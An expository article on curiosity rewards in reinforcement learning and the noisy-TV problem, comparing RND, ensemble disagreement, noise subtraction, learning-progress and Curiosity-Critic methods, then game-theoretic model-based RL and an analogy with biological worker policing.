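Features from an inverse model can leave out noise the agent doesn't affect, such as leaves in a breeze, but not noise it can trigger, such as a television it controls. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, found a natural example in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which a car robs banks in a maze. The banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves the maze. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting such features kept driving in and out and dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict.

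Other remedies replace the prediction error with a reward that should fade at a noisy television but not in an unexplored room.

### A question with a fixed answer

In 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed giving the predictor a question that always has a definite answer. Their method, RND, uses a target network whose weights are random and never change. The target turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor f̂ sees the same observation and learns to produce the same list. The reward is its error:

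r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The predictor learns to match the target network's output for the current image rather than forecast the next one, so the correct answer doesn't depend on chance. An engineer can also give both networks the same design, so that the predictor is capable of matching the target. The remaining error comes mostly from a lack of training on similar images. For example, a screen that shows one random digit at a time has only ten possible images. The predictor soon learns the target's output for all ten, and the reward fades even though the next digit is still unpredictable.

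Burda and colleagues tested RND on six Atari games with rare rewards, training on about 2 billion frames. They compared it with an agent that had no curiosity bonus and with one rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation's features. All three received the game's own rewards. The table gives average final scores.

| Game | RND | Error in predicting the next observation | No bonus | Average human |
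|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent rewarded for its forecasting errors got stuck going back and forth between two rooms because of the game's sticky actions. On the other games, RND's advantage ranged from large to none.

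RND agents also had habits unrelated to noise. Once an agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped on and off a disappearing bridge. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay rewarding because they are hard to reach and so rare in the training data. The agent also seldom finished the level, which requires saving two of the four keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer ones.

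Endlessly new images can still attract an RND agent. The target's output for each image is fixed, but a screen of 100 black or white pixels can show about 10³⁰ different images, so nearly every one is new to the predictor. In a grid world with several rooms, Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that RND explored well without a noisy television but poorly with one.

### Rewarding disagreement

An ensemble offers another way to detect a lack of data. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), by Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, trains several predictors of the next state and rewards the policy for the variance of their predictions:

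r = Var[f₁(s, a), f₂(s, a), …, fₖ(s, a)].

At the digit screen, every ensemble member learns to predict the average, 4.5. If each one trains on its own resample of n digits, the variance between their predictions is roughly 8.25/n, which is 0.8 after ten digits and 0.08 after a hundred. The squared error stays at 8.25. Disagreement can also fade when the predictors are too limited for the task. If they could only fit straight lines to the lamp in the corridor, they would all settle on the same flat line and agree on a wrong prediction.

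An agent can compute prediction error only after it has acted and seen the result, but it can compute disagreement from predictions alone, even inside an imagined rollout. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses this in an agent called Plan2Explore. An ensemble predicts the next compressed state, and the policy trains in the world model to reach states where the ensemble members will disagree. The agent can therefore plan a route to uncertain states before it has ever visited them. The paper tested the agent on 20 control tasks, using images and no task rewards during exploration. It reports the best results of the time on tasks revealed only after exploration.

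An ensemble's extra predictors take memory and computing time. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, ten times as many as the single predictor in two of the methods it was compared with.

RND may provide a signal similar to the variance of an ensemble's predictions with less compute. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks of matching design, RND's expected error equals that variance. Real networks are finite, so the two can differ in practice.

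### Why disagreement can be both a reward and a penalty

MOPO and similar methods subtract an uncertainty estimate from the reward, while curiosity methods add one. Both treat disagreement between models as a sign that data are scarce. In the earlier five-model example, a curious policy tries the unfamiliar action to collect the missing data, while a cautious policy avoids it because offline training collects no new data to correct the models before someone relies on them.

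The reward also shrinks each time the policy returns to the same place, because the ensemble trains on what happened there and its members' predictions move closer together. An offline penalty doesn't shrink like this, since no new data arrive.

A wrong estimate has different consequences for the two kinds of policy.

| Mistake in the uncertainty estimate | Policy penalised for uncertainty | Policy rewarded for uncertainty |
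|---|---|---|
| Too low, because the models share an error | Can exploit the error | Has no reason to investigate |
| Too high, because the models disagree about noise | Avoids a place it could safely use | Keeps watching the noise |

Training steers a policy towards states where errors in the ensemble's uncertainty estimate raise the policy's score. These errors are underestimates when uncertainty is penalised and overestimates when it is rewarded. Evidence that an ensemble works well as a penalty is therefore weak evidence that it works well as a reward, and vice versa.

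The driving agent of Liu, Peng and colleagues used disagreement both as a reward while it collected data and as a filter on its imagined rollouts.

### Noise that ensembles don't average away

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested whether ensembles avoid the noisy-television trap in practice. In a grid world, the ensemble agent explored well with or without an action that replaced about half of its view with random values. They then added an action to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* that replaced the next frame with random photographs, and the ensemble, RND and inverse-feature agents all fell into the trap. In Mario, the ensemble did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs.

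They suggest that these methods misjudge epistemic uncertainty when the trap contains many new states. The digit example shows how this could happen. The variance for one digit, 8.25/n, tends to zero as the number of views n grows, but a screen of 1,000 independent random digits would still have a total variance of about 82 after a hundred views. A new room that differs from a familiar one in only a few pixels could produce less variance than that. Each random picture is also the input to the next prediction, and the ensemble members may disagree about what follows an image that none of them has trained on.

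### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose a predictor with two outputs, a mean μ for the next state and a variance σ² for the noise around it. The reward is

r = ‖s′ − μ‖² − wσ²,

where σ² is summed over all the pixels and w is a weight. At the digit screen, a trained predictor outputs a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 8.25. With w = 1, the average reward is then 8.25 − 8.25 = 0. The method needs only one network, and it can deal with noise that the agent triggers, because both outputs depend on the action.

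To learn the variance, training minimises, for each pixel,

(squared error)/σ² + b log σ².

The first term discourages a small variance where errors are large, and the second discourages a large variance everywhere. The minimum is at σ² = (average squared error)/b, so with b = 1 the predicted variance tends to match that error.

The variance output doesn't distinguish between causes of error. If the predictor is still learning a complicated room, its remaining mistakes can be treated as noise, and the reward may vanish before it has learned the room. Mavor-Parker and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees a clean separation between noise and learnable error, and that variance estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar places.

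In tests in the grid world, Mario and Space Invaders, subtracting the estimated noise let the agent keep exploring with the television present. Adding this subtraction to the inverse-feature agent also removed the trap in Bank Heist. But the results depended on the settings.

| Environment and measure | w | b | Without television | With television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, new states visited | 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
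| Grid world, new states visited | 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| Mario, greatest distance | 2 | 1 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario, greatest distance | 2 | 10 | 1,092 | 451 |

In Mario, the setting that led the agent to explore furthest without the television performed worst when the television was present. A higher b makes the predictor attribute less of its error to noise, so the agent keeps getting rewarded for visiting both hard places and random ones.

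### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber's second design rewarded the agent for learning progress, measured as the drop in prediction error. In the room where the error starts at 20 and halves with each visit, the agent receives a reward of 10, then 5. At the digit screen, its average reward is zero once the predictor has learned the average digit.

Progress is harder to measure than to define because the agent never observes the average error. It observes only the error on one digit at a time, which ranges from 0.25 to 20.25. The difference between two of these errors averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 10, as large as the biggest reward in the room.

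A program can instead test the predictor on the same digit before and after training on it. But training nearly always improves the prediction of the example just used. Suppose each update moves the guess a tenth of the way towards the digit. After a 9, the guess rises from 4.5 to 4.95 and the squared error falls from 20.25 to 16.4, although the predictor has learned nothing that helps with the next digit. Each update cuts the error by 19%, so the reward from the screen averages about 1.6 per step for as long as the agent watches. The reward from the room would be lower than that by the agent's fourth visit.

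Testing each new version of the predictor on everything the agent has seen would give a steadier measure, but the total computation would grow with the square of the number of steps. Burda and colleagues cited the amount of computation that progress measures require as a reason for using RND instead.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a second network to make the comparison cheaper. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), works in cycles:

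1. The agent acts, and the program stores the current predictor's error for each observation and action.
2. The program updates the predictor. It also trains an error network g on the stored errors, so that g estimates how large the error would have been before the update.
3. In the next cycle, the reward is the estimated old error minus the actual new one.

The errors are logarithms of the mean squared error, so the reward is

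r = g(s, a) − log(current mean squared error).

With logarithms, each halving of the error adds the same amount to the reward, about 0.69, whether the error falls from 20 to 10 or from 0.2 to 0.1. At the digit screen, g learns the average log error. Individual rewards still range from −1.7 for a 0 or a 9 to 2.7 for a 4 or a 5, but they average zero, and policy training averages over many of them.

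Hou and colleagues also relate LPM to information gain, which measures how much new data change a learner's beliefs about its model. Under simplifying assumptions, including noise of a constant size, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and one is zero exactly when the other is. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but this lower bound alone doesn't prove that a larger reward means more information.

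### How well does LPM explore?

One test used the car in the valley, whose sensors report its position and speed. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table shows what percentage of 100 position-and-speed regions each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-model features | 90.9 | 12.8 |
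| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |

LPM lost the least coverage to noise, but its lead over the ensemble could be due to chance, since its five runs with noise had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. The ensemble's lead without noise is clearer. The ensemble would have been the better choice here for an engineer who expected little randomness and could spare the extra computing time.

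In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM reached 1,434 on average when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when an idle action displayed random photographs. It beat every other method in both cases. Without noise, a method that rewards observations unlike earlier ones in the same run did slightly better than LPM.

LPM also scored best in four of six Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it earned points within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million to reach comparable scores. These runs were much shorter than the original RND experiments, so they show that LPM improves faster early in training, but not that it reaches a higher final score.

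### Estimating the error that will remain

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, reward the agent for all the improvement still to come. In the room, the successive falls in error add up to (20 − 10) + (10 − 5) + (5 − 2.5) + …, and the intermediate terms cancel. The total is the current error minus the error left at the end of training. This gives the reward

r = e(s, a) − c(s, a),

where e is the current error and c is a second network's estimate of the error that will remain. They call this network the critic. If c is always zero, the formula gives Schmidhuber's 1990 design. If c is the error after one update, it gives one-step learning progress.

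No one knows the final error in advance, so the critic trains on the predictor's error just after each update. It pools results from many similar states, which makes it less erratic than a single before-and-after comparison. Its task is also easier than the predictor's, because it only has to learn how large the errors are, not what the next image will be.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the idea in a 30 × 30 grid where each cell displays a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell's pattern is fixed. In the right half, it changes at random on every visit. The agent starts on the border between the two halves. The table shows the predictor's average error on the learnable cells after 35,000 steps, over five runs, and how much time the agent spent there late in training.

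| Reward | Error on learnable cells | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND, given the pattern | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND, given the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, told the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

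The two RND results differ only in whether the networks receive the position or the pattern as input. RND learns all the positions because there are a limited number of them, but in the random half it receives a new pattern at every step. One-step progress did worse than moving at random, as expected from the arithmetic of the digit screen.

Random movement did well because the grid had no walls and the learnable half was next to the starting point. Bhaskara and Wang point out that it would do much worse in a maze. They left out ensembles because they compared only methods with a single world model, and they have not yet tested the critic on large environments such as Atari games.

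The bonus for rarely visited cells kept the agent in the learnable half longer than random movement did, yet its predictor ended with more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the higher error to time spent on random cells, but that can't be the whole reason. The order in which the predictor saw the cells may also have mattered, although the experiment doesn't test this.

The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400. If the estimate for a random cell is too low, the agent keeps earning reward there, and its visits provide the data to correct the estimate. An estimate that is too high for a learnable cell is harder to correct, because the reward disappears and the agent may stop visiting.

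### Information gain and hidden states

Information gain addresses noise most directly, because an observation earns reward only if it changes what the learner believes. Suppose the predictor's uncertainty about an average has variance v and the noise around that average has variance σ². If both follow normal distributions, one more observation provides an expected gain of

½ ln(1 + v/σ²).

After n observations, v is about σ²/n, so the gain is about 0.35 after one observation and 0.005 after a hundred. A disagreement reward depends only on v, while this reward divides v by the noise variance σ², because a single observation reveals less when the noise is larger.

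For a neural network, the calculation requires a probability distribution over its weights. VIME, a 2016 method, does this approximately; *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes it as rewarding information gain about learned dynamics. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) point out in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* that a related method gives only one reward per batch of experience, because training on the batch changes the weights once. To find out which observation was informative, the method has to process them one by one.

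Information gain is easier to calculate for simple models. *Receding Horizon Curiosity* (Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues, 2019) uses a model that is linear in a fixed set of features, so the information gain, meaning how much new data would reduce the model's uncertainty, can be calculated exactly. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, the method learned accurate models faster than an ensemble-based planner and used far less computation. But optimising the information gain became computationally demanding even for moderately larger models.

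Tinker and colleagues avoid distributions over weights by measuring changes in the model's hidden state instead. Before each observation, the model gives a distribution p(z) for its internal state, and after the observation it gives a revised distribution q(z). The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

r = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

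Training the model reduces this divergence and improves its forecasts. Wall colours that change at random on every step don't help with forecasts, so the model doesn't learn to store them, and seeing them doesn't change its hidden state. If a random picture stayed on a screen for several steps, storing it would improve the forecasts, so each new picture could still produce a reward.

The reward was tested in T-shaped mazes, with 360 simulated agents of each type. In one maze, a nearby exit gave a reward of 1 and a harder one gave either 0 or 10, with equal probability. Agents rewarded for prediction error chose the better exit significantly less often when the walls near the poor one kept changing colour. The colour changes affected agents rewarded for hidden-state changes much less. The agents saw only 8 × 8 pixels, so this is far from a test on realistic video.

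### Giving up on hard problems

Some noise-resistant rewards, such as those from ensembles, take more computing time. Others need only a single extra network, but its estimates may be slow or wrong. In a test by Hou and colleagues with pairs of handwritten digits, the reward from noise subtraction took about 400 training steps to reach zero, compared with about 150 for LPM. Until then, the noise-subtraction reward was higher for random pairs than for predictable ones, so an agent would have preferred the random pairs.

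It is harder to decide how long an agent should persist when its predictions aren't improving. Suppose a room contains a machine whose behaviour follows a complicated rule. The predictor's error stays at 20 for 200 visits, then drops to zero once it learns the rule. An agent rewarded for learning progress receives nothing during those 200 visits, so it has no incentive to stay. Curiosity-Critic may learn to treat the error of 20 as permanent, and a predictor with a variance output may treat it as noise. An ensemble rewards the agent for staying only if its members make different mistakes. Raw prediction error would keep the agent at the machine until the predictor learned the rule, but it is also the reward most likely to leave an agent stuck in front of a television.

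*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) argues that a network may be learning even while its error is flat or rising. Its method therefore estimates progress from how training changes the network's parameters, which might detect learning before the error falls. A designer who relies on the error alone can't tell whether 200 visits were to the learnable machine or to a random screen, so making the agent give up on the screen sooner also makes it give up on the machine sooner.

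## Are the two networks in conflict, and are the penalties a form of policing?

A curiosity policy is rewarded for the predictor's errors, and training the predictor takes that reward away. Game theorists call a game zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. A prediction error of 8 is a loss of 8 for the predictor and a reward of 8 for the policy, so the two payoffs sum to zero at each step.

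Schmidhuber describes his 1990 design in these terms. The description is only approximate over a whole training run, because the policy maximises discounted future errors while the predictor usually minimises its average error over stored transitions. Many agents also receive a task reward, which does not add to the predictor's loss.

The conflict is useful as long as the predictor can respond by learning, but it can't learn to predict static on a television. A zero-sum game doesn't have to reward noise, though. In a 1997 design by Schmidhuber, two policies jointly propose experiments with yes-or-no outcomes and bet on the results, and the loser gives up reward to the winner. If both policies have learned that a coin is fair, an even bet on it has an expected reward of zero for each, and a small penalty for each step of computation makes that expected reward negative.

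### Generative adversarial networks as a kind of curiosity

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that learns to produce realistic data, such as images. A generator makes images, and a discriminator judges whether an image comes from a set of real ones. Schmidhuber argues that this is a special case of his 1990 design:

1. Each run lasts one step. The policy receives no observation and uses random numbers to produce an image, which is its action.
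2. In a fixed share of runs, the program replaces that image with a real one.
3. The environment returns 1 if the image belongs to the real set and 0 otherwise.
4. The world model predicts this number from the image, and the policy trains to increase the model's error.

The policy is then the generator and the world model is the discriminator. If the model gives a generated image a 10% chance of being real, its squared error is 0.01, and if it gives the image a 90% chance, the error is 0.81. The policy therefore gets more reward by making images that look real. The noisy-TV problem doesn't arise, because the correct answer for each image never changes. For this reason, Schmidhuber sees no obvious reason to expect that rewarding learning progress would improve GANs.

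The mapping works mathematically, but a special case can still be a new idea. Someone had to think of an environment whose only output is the answer to this question and see that it would be useful for making images. Schmidhuber is also arguing for the priority of his own work.

The published dispute is about another of Schmidhuber's designs, predictability minimisation, from 1991. An encoder turns data into a list of numbers, and a predictor guesses each number from the others. The encoder trains to make the guesses wrong, which pushes the numbers towards being independent of one another. "Generative Adversarial Nets", which introduced GANs in 2014, claimed that this was not a minimax game, in which one network maximises what the other minimises. It described the competition as an addition to some other training task. Schmidhuber replies that there was no other task. He quotes his papers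 from 1996 and 1999, which support him by describing the two networks as pursuing opposite sides of essentially the same objective. Some versions of the design did include an optional decoder that reconstructed the data, which may have contributed to the disagreement.

### Leaders and followers

Training a policy in a world model is not zero-sum. When the policy finds a gap in a wall that exists only in the model, the model's loss doesn't change, because it is computed only on real transitions. Both networks can also succeed, if the model is accurate and the policy finds the exit.

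Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat online training as a game in which each player has its own objective. The policy maximises its return in the model, and the model minimises its prediction error on the states that the policy visits in the real environment. At an equilibrium, neither can improve its own score by changing alone. Rajeswaran and colleagues show that the real return then falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

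ε_π + √ε_M/(1−γ)² + D/(1−γ).

Here ε_π is how far the policy falls short of the best return in the model, and ε_M is the model's average error on the policy's real runs. D measures how differently the best real policy would move in the model and in reality.

More computation and data can reduce ε_π and ε_M, but D may remain large. Suppose the maze has a short route and a long route to the exit, and the model wrongly shows a wall across the short one. The policy takes the long route, which the model predicts perfectly. Both ε_π and ε_M are zero, so training changes neither network, and the robot keeps taking the long route. An equilibrium therefore guarantees a good policy only if the model is also accurate about routes the policy doesn't take.

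Reaching an equilibrium is difficult when both networks change at once. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that small simultaneous updates were slow. Large ones were unstable, because each network adapted to a version of the other that no longer existed. They therefore use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. In practice, the leader changes slowly while the follower adapts almost completely after each change. Either network can lead:

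- **Policy as leader:** collect data with the current policy, refit the model to those data, then change the policy a little.
- **Model as leader:** train the policy almost fully in the current model, collect data with it, then change the model a little.

This connects two older approaches to the same problem. One limits changes to the policy, and the other lets the policy change freely and adds its new data to the old.

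In theory, a leader takes the follower's response into account. A policy that did so would gain nothing from the imaginary gap, because a model refitted to its real run would include the wall. The practical algorithm omits the part of the gradient that describes this response because it takes a lot of computation. The policy therefore learns from the refitted model only after the robot has hit the wall. Even so, Rajeswaran and colleagues report that their methods needed less data than earlier ones and could handle tasks as complex as controlling a robotic hand.

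### Training the model against the policy

A designer can make the game zero-sum on purpose. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) trains an offline world model both to predict the recorded transitions and to lower the policy's return. In theory, the policy maximises its return in the worst model that still fits the records closely. The real environment is very likely to be among the models that fit, so the policy's real return is very likely to be at least as high as its worst-case return.

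Finding the worst model exactly is impractical, so RAMBO alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the model to minimise

λĴ(π) − (average log-probability of the recorded transitions).

The adjustment works like a policy gradient in reverse. It makes next states more probable if they lead to lower returns than the model currently predicts.

Suppose the records contain only one action, which succeeded in 20% of its tries, and success is worth 1. If the policy takes this action and the model gives it a success probability of p, the loss is

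λp − 0.2 ln p − 0.8 ln(1 − p).

With λ = 0, the minimum is at p = 0.2. With λ = 0.1, it moves only to 0.185, because the records hold it in place. If the policy instead takes an action with no records, only the term λp depends on that action, and the loss is lowest when the predicted chance of success is zero. (A neural network wouldn't separate the two actions so cleanly, since changing one prediction also changes others.)

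RAMBO needs no separate estimate of uncertainty. MOPO and MOReL lower the reward where the model is uncertain, whereas RAMBO changes what the model predicts will happen there. Ni and colleagues still group RAMBO and MOPO together as methods that guard, with varying strictness, against the worst plausible model.

On 12 D4RL datasets of simulated robots, RAMBO averaged 68.9, compared with 64.4 for MOReL and 34.5 for MOPO. Without the adversarial term, it averaged 57.9. That comparison overstates the term's benefit, because Rigter and colleagues chose the best of three settings for each dataset by testing in the environment. One of the three was λ = 0, which turns the term off, and some datasets did best with it. When they chose the settings without testing in the environment, RAMBO still averaged 65.5, which is better evidence that adversarial training helps. In six ant mazes, however, RAMBO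 averaged 11, compared with 63 for the best method without a world model.

### Why designers block the reward gradient

Reversing the sign of λ in RAMBO's loss would train the model to raise the policy's return. In the same example, λ = −0.1 raises the success probability of the recorded action from 0.2 to 0.217. For the action with no records, the loss is lowest when the model predicts certain success. Training would likewise push the maze model to open gaps in any wall that the records didn't cover.

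Many programs improve a policy by calculating how small changes in its weights would affect the imagined return. The calculation runs back through the world model, so it can also give the effect of changing the model's weights. If a program accidentally applied those changes too, the model would learn to predict success whatever the policy did. Designers therefore treat the model's weights as constants while training the policy. Dreamer, for example, passes gradients through the model but uses them to change only the policy.

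The model can still learn to predict rewards. World-VLA-Loop's video model learns to predict success, but training compares its predictions with what happened, so predicting success for a failed attempt increases the model's loss.

Blocking the gradient stops training from creating errors that suit the policy, but the policy can still find and exploit errors that are already there. In online training, the policy also influences the model by determining which transitions the model learns from.

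Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, deliberately let the return influence the model, but they change the score to compensate. Both networks maximise the same objective. In simplified form, an imagined run with return R scores

log R + log(p/q),

where p is the run's probability in the real environment and q is its probability in the model. A run that the model makes too probable loses points. The average score over imagined runs can never exceed the logarithm of the real average return, so raising it raises a lower bound on real performance.

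Suppose a policy's return is 3 in a quarter of real runs and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.5. The model that maximises the objective gives each outcome a probability of one half, so its predicted average return is 2. But the score corrects for this optimism:

- **Return of 3:** log 3 + log(0.25/0.5) = log 1.5.
- **Return of 1:** log 1 + log(0.75/0.5) = log 1.5.

Both scores equal the logarithm of the true average. Anyone who used this model with the ordinary reward would overestimate the return by a third. Blocking the gradient avoids this danger.

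Because p is unknown, the program trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from those the model generates. If the classifier gives a transition a 10% chance of being real, the program estimates p/q as 0.1/0.9 and subtracts about 2.2 from the score. The model learns to generate transitions that the classifier labels as real, as in a GAN. The lower bound holds only if the classifier is perfect, so a policy could still exploit its errors.

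Eysenbach and colleagues report that the optimistic model helped exploration in simple tasks. A practical version, which departs from the theory in several ways, performed about as well as earlier model-based methods and better on some tasks where exploration was difficult.

### What biologists mean by policing

Honeybee workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that other workers remove most of these eggs, a behaviour called worker policing.

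Relatedness helps to explain why workers police each other's eggs. A worker's relatedness is 1/4 to the queen's sons, 3/8 to the sons of a worker with the same father, and 1/8 to the sons of a worker with a different father. A queen usually mates with many males. If ten fathers contribute equally, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.15, so she passes on more of her genes by helping to raise the queen's sons than other workers' sons. Policing takes away most of what a worker could gain by laying her own eggs.

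In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, Frank (1995) asked more generally how groups suppress competition among their members. The question applies to the earliest cells, where a molecule that copied itself without contributing to the cell could have displaced molecules that contributed. Frank (1996) lists Ratnieks and Visscher's work among the studies that his theory extends.

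The model appears in updated form in Frank (2009), *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*. Members of a group compete for shares of a resource, and the competition damages it. Each member has a competitiveness I and invests an amount A in policing. The group averages are G and P, and c is the cost of policing. A member's success is

(1 − cA) × [P + (1 − P)I/G] × [1 − (1 − P)G].

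The first factor is what remains after the contribution to policing. The second is the member's share, since policing divides a fraction P of the resource equally and leaves the rest to competition. The third is the value of the resource after the damage.

For c = 0.4, the table gives the values at which no member would do better by changing its behaviour. The similarity r is the correlation between a member's behaviour and its group's, which often reflects relatedness. The expressed competition is (1 − P)G.

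| Similarity r | Investment in policing | Competitiveness | Expressed competition | Success | Success without policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Policing increases as group members become less similar, which Frank calls surprising. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing adds little, while less similar members have more to gain from it. Members also become more competitive under policing, because it prevents much of the harm they would otherwise suffer from competing. If the policing suddenly stopped, the group would be worse off than one that had never been policed.

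Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, credits the biologist Egbert Leigh with first expressing the underlying idea. Leigh was writing about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. It normally gives each chromosome an equal chance of being passed on, so a gene can leave more copies only by helping the whole organism reproduce. Some genes break this rule. For example, a gene on the X chromosome may pass on more copies of itself by biasing the offspring's sex ratio. Leigh argued that the rest of the genome, a "parliament of genes", would tend to suppress such genes because the distortion harms most other genes.

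*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) tested this argument with mathematical models and simulations. In these models, a suppressor spreads if it reduces the organism's number of offspring by less than the distortion does. If suppression causes a 15% reduction, a distortion that causes an 8% reduction can persist, but one that causes a 23% reduction leads a suppressor to spread. Selection tends to make distorting genes stronger until they cross that threshold.

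The strength of distortion also depends on the size of the majority. If distorting genes and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion is θ/(1 − θ) of its full strength, where θ is the share of the genome that benefits. For one kind of sex-ratio distortion in humans, Scott and West estimate θ at about 0.04, which gives an average distortion of about 4% of full strength.

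### Comparing penalties with policing

The resemblance between these mechanisms and the defences against exploitation is an analogy, not an experimental finding. The table compares policing with an uncertainty penalty.

| | Policing | Uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from the behaviour? | The egg-laying worker or the distorting gene, which leaves more copies | Only the policy's predicted return rises |
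| Who loses? | Other members of the group | Whoever relies on the policy |
| Who detects it? | Other workers, or suppressor genes | The ensemble |
| Who pays for enforcement? | The members that police | The user, through computing time and missed opportunities |
| Does enforcement remove the gain? | Largely, if few deviations escape | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the false gain |

The analogy is strongest in the last row. Neither mechanism has to make the behaviour impossible, since it is enough to make it unprofitable.

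Random choice can also remove a gain. Fair meiosis does this by giving each chromosome an equal chance of being passed on. ME-TRPO's random switching between models has a similar effect, because the policy gains from an error in one model only when that model is chosen.

The two cases are less similar in how they detect the behaviour. A worker insect that removes an egg has found the product of the behaviour itself. An ensemble detects only disagreement among its models, so it can also flag good routes through unfamiliar rooms, and it misses errors that all the models share.

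Enforcing the penalty doesn't make an ensemble's members less accurate, since they train on the same records with or without it. RAMBO is closer to policing in this respect, because its world model loses some accuracy. In the worked example, the model's prediction for the recorded action moved from the correct 0.2 to 0.185 as training lowered the policy's return. But this happens only because the designer chose a loss function that trades accuracy for a lower return, whereas an animal or gene that makes a sacrifice to police others can benefit from the result.

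Retraining is even less like policing, because it corrects the exploited network instead of penalising the policy. The policy then changes because the false route no longer appears to yield a high reward.

In curiosity methods, the policy actually receives its reward from the television. Noise-resistant rewards remove that gain, so their effect resembles policing. But the designer, not the predictor, brings this about by changing what the policy is rewarded for.

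The two mechanisms also have different origins. Biologists have to explain why policing persists when a member could benefit by leaving the work to others. Frank's answer depends on how similar the members are and how much fitness they lose by policing, and Leigh's depends on most genes having a common interest. The two networks have objectives that a designer wrote, and they don't compete to reproduce. The Doom controller did come from an evolution strategy, but its variants competed for a score the designer had chosen, in a model that didn't evolve with them. The results about relatedness and majorities therefore don't apply to the networks. A larger ensemble may detect more errors, but not because more of its members have an interest in stopping them.

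A penalty also would not evolve if the policy's own training controlled it. In Frank's model, self-interested members can benefit from putting effort into policing because it protects a resource they share. By contrast, a penalty only lowers the policy's training score, by λ times the estimated uncertainty. If the program adjusted λ to raise that score, as it adjusts the policy's weights, it would push λ to zero.
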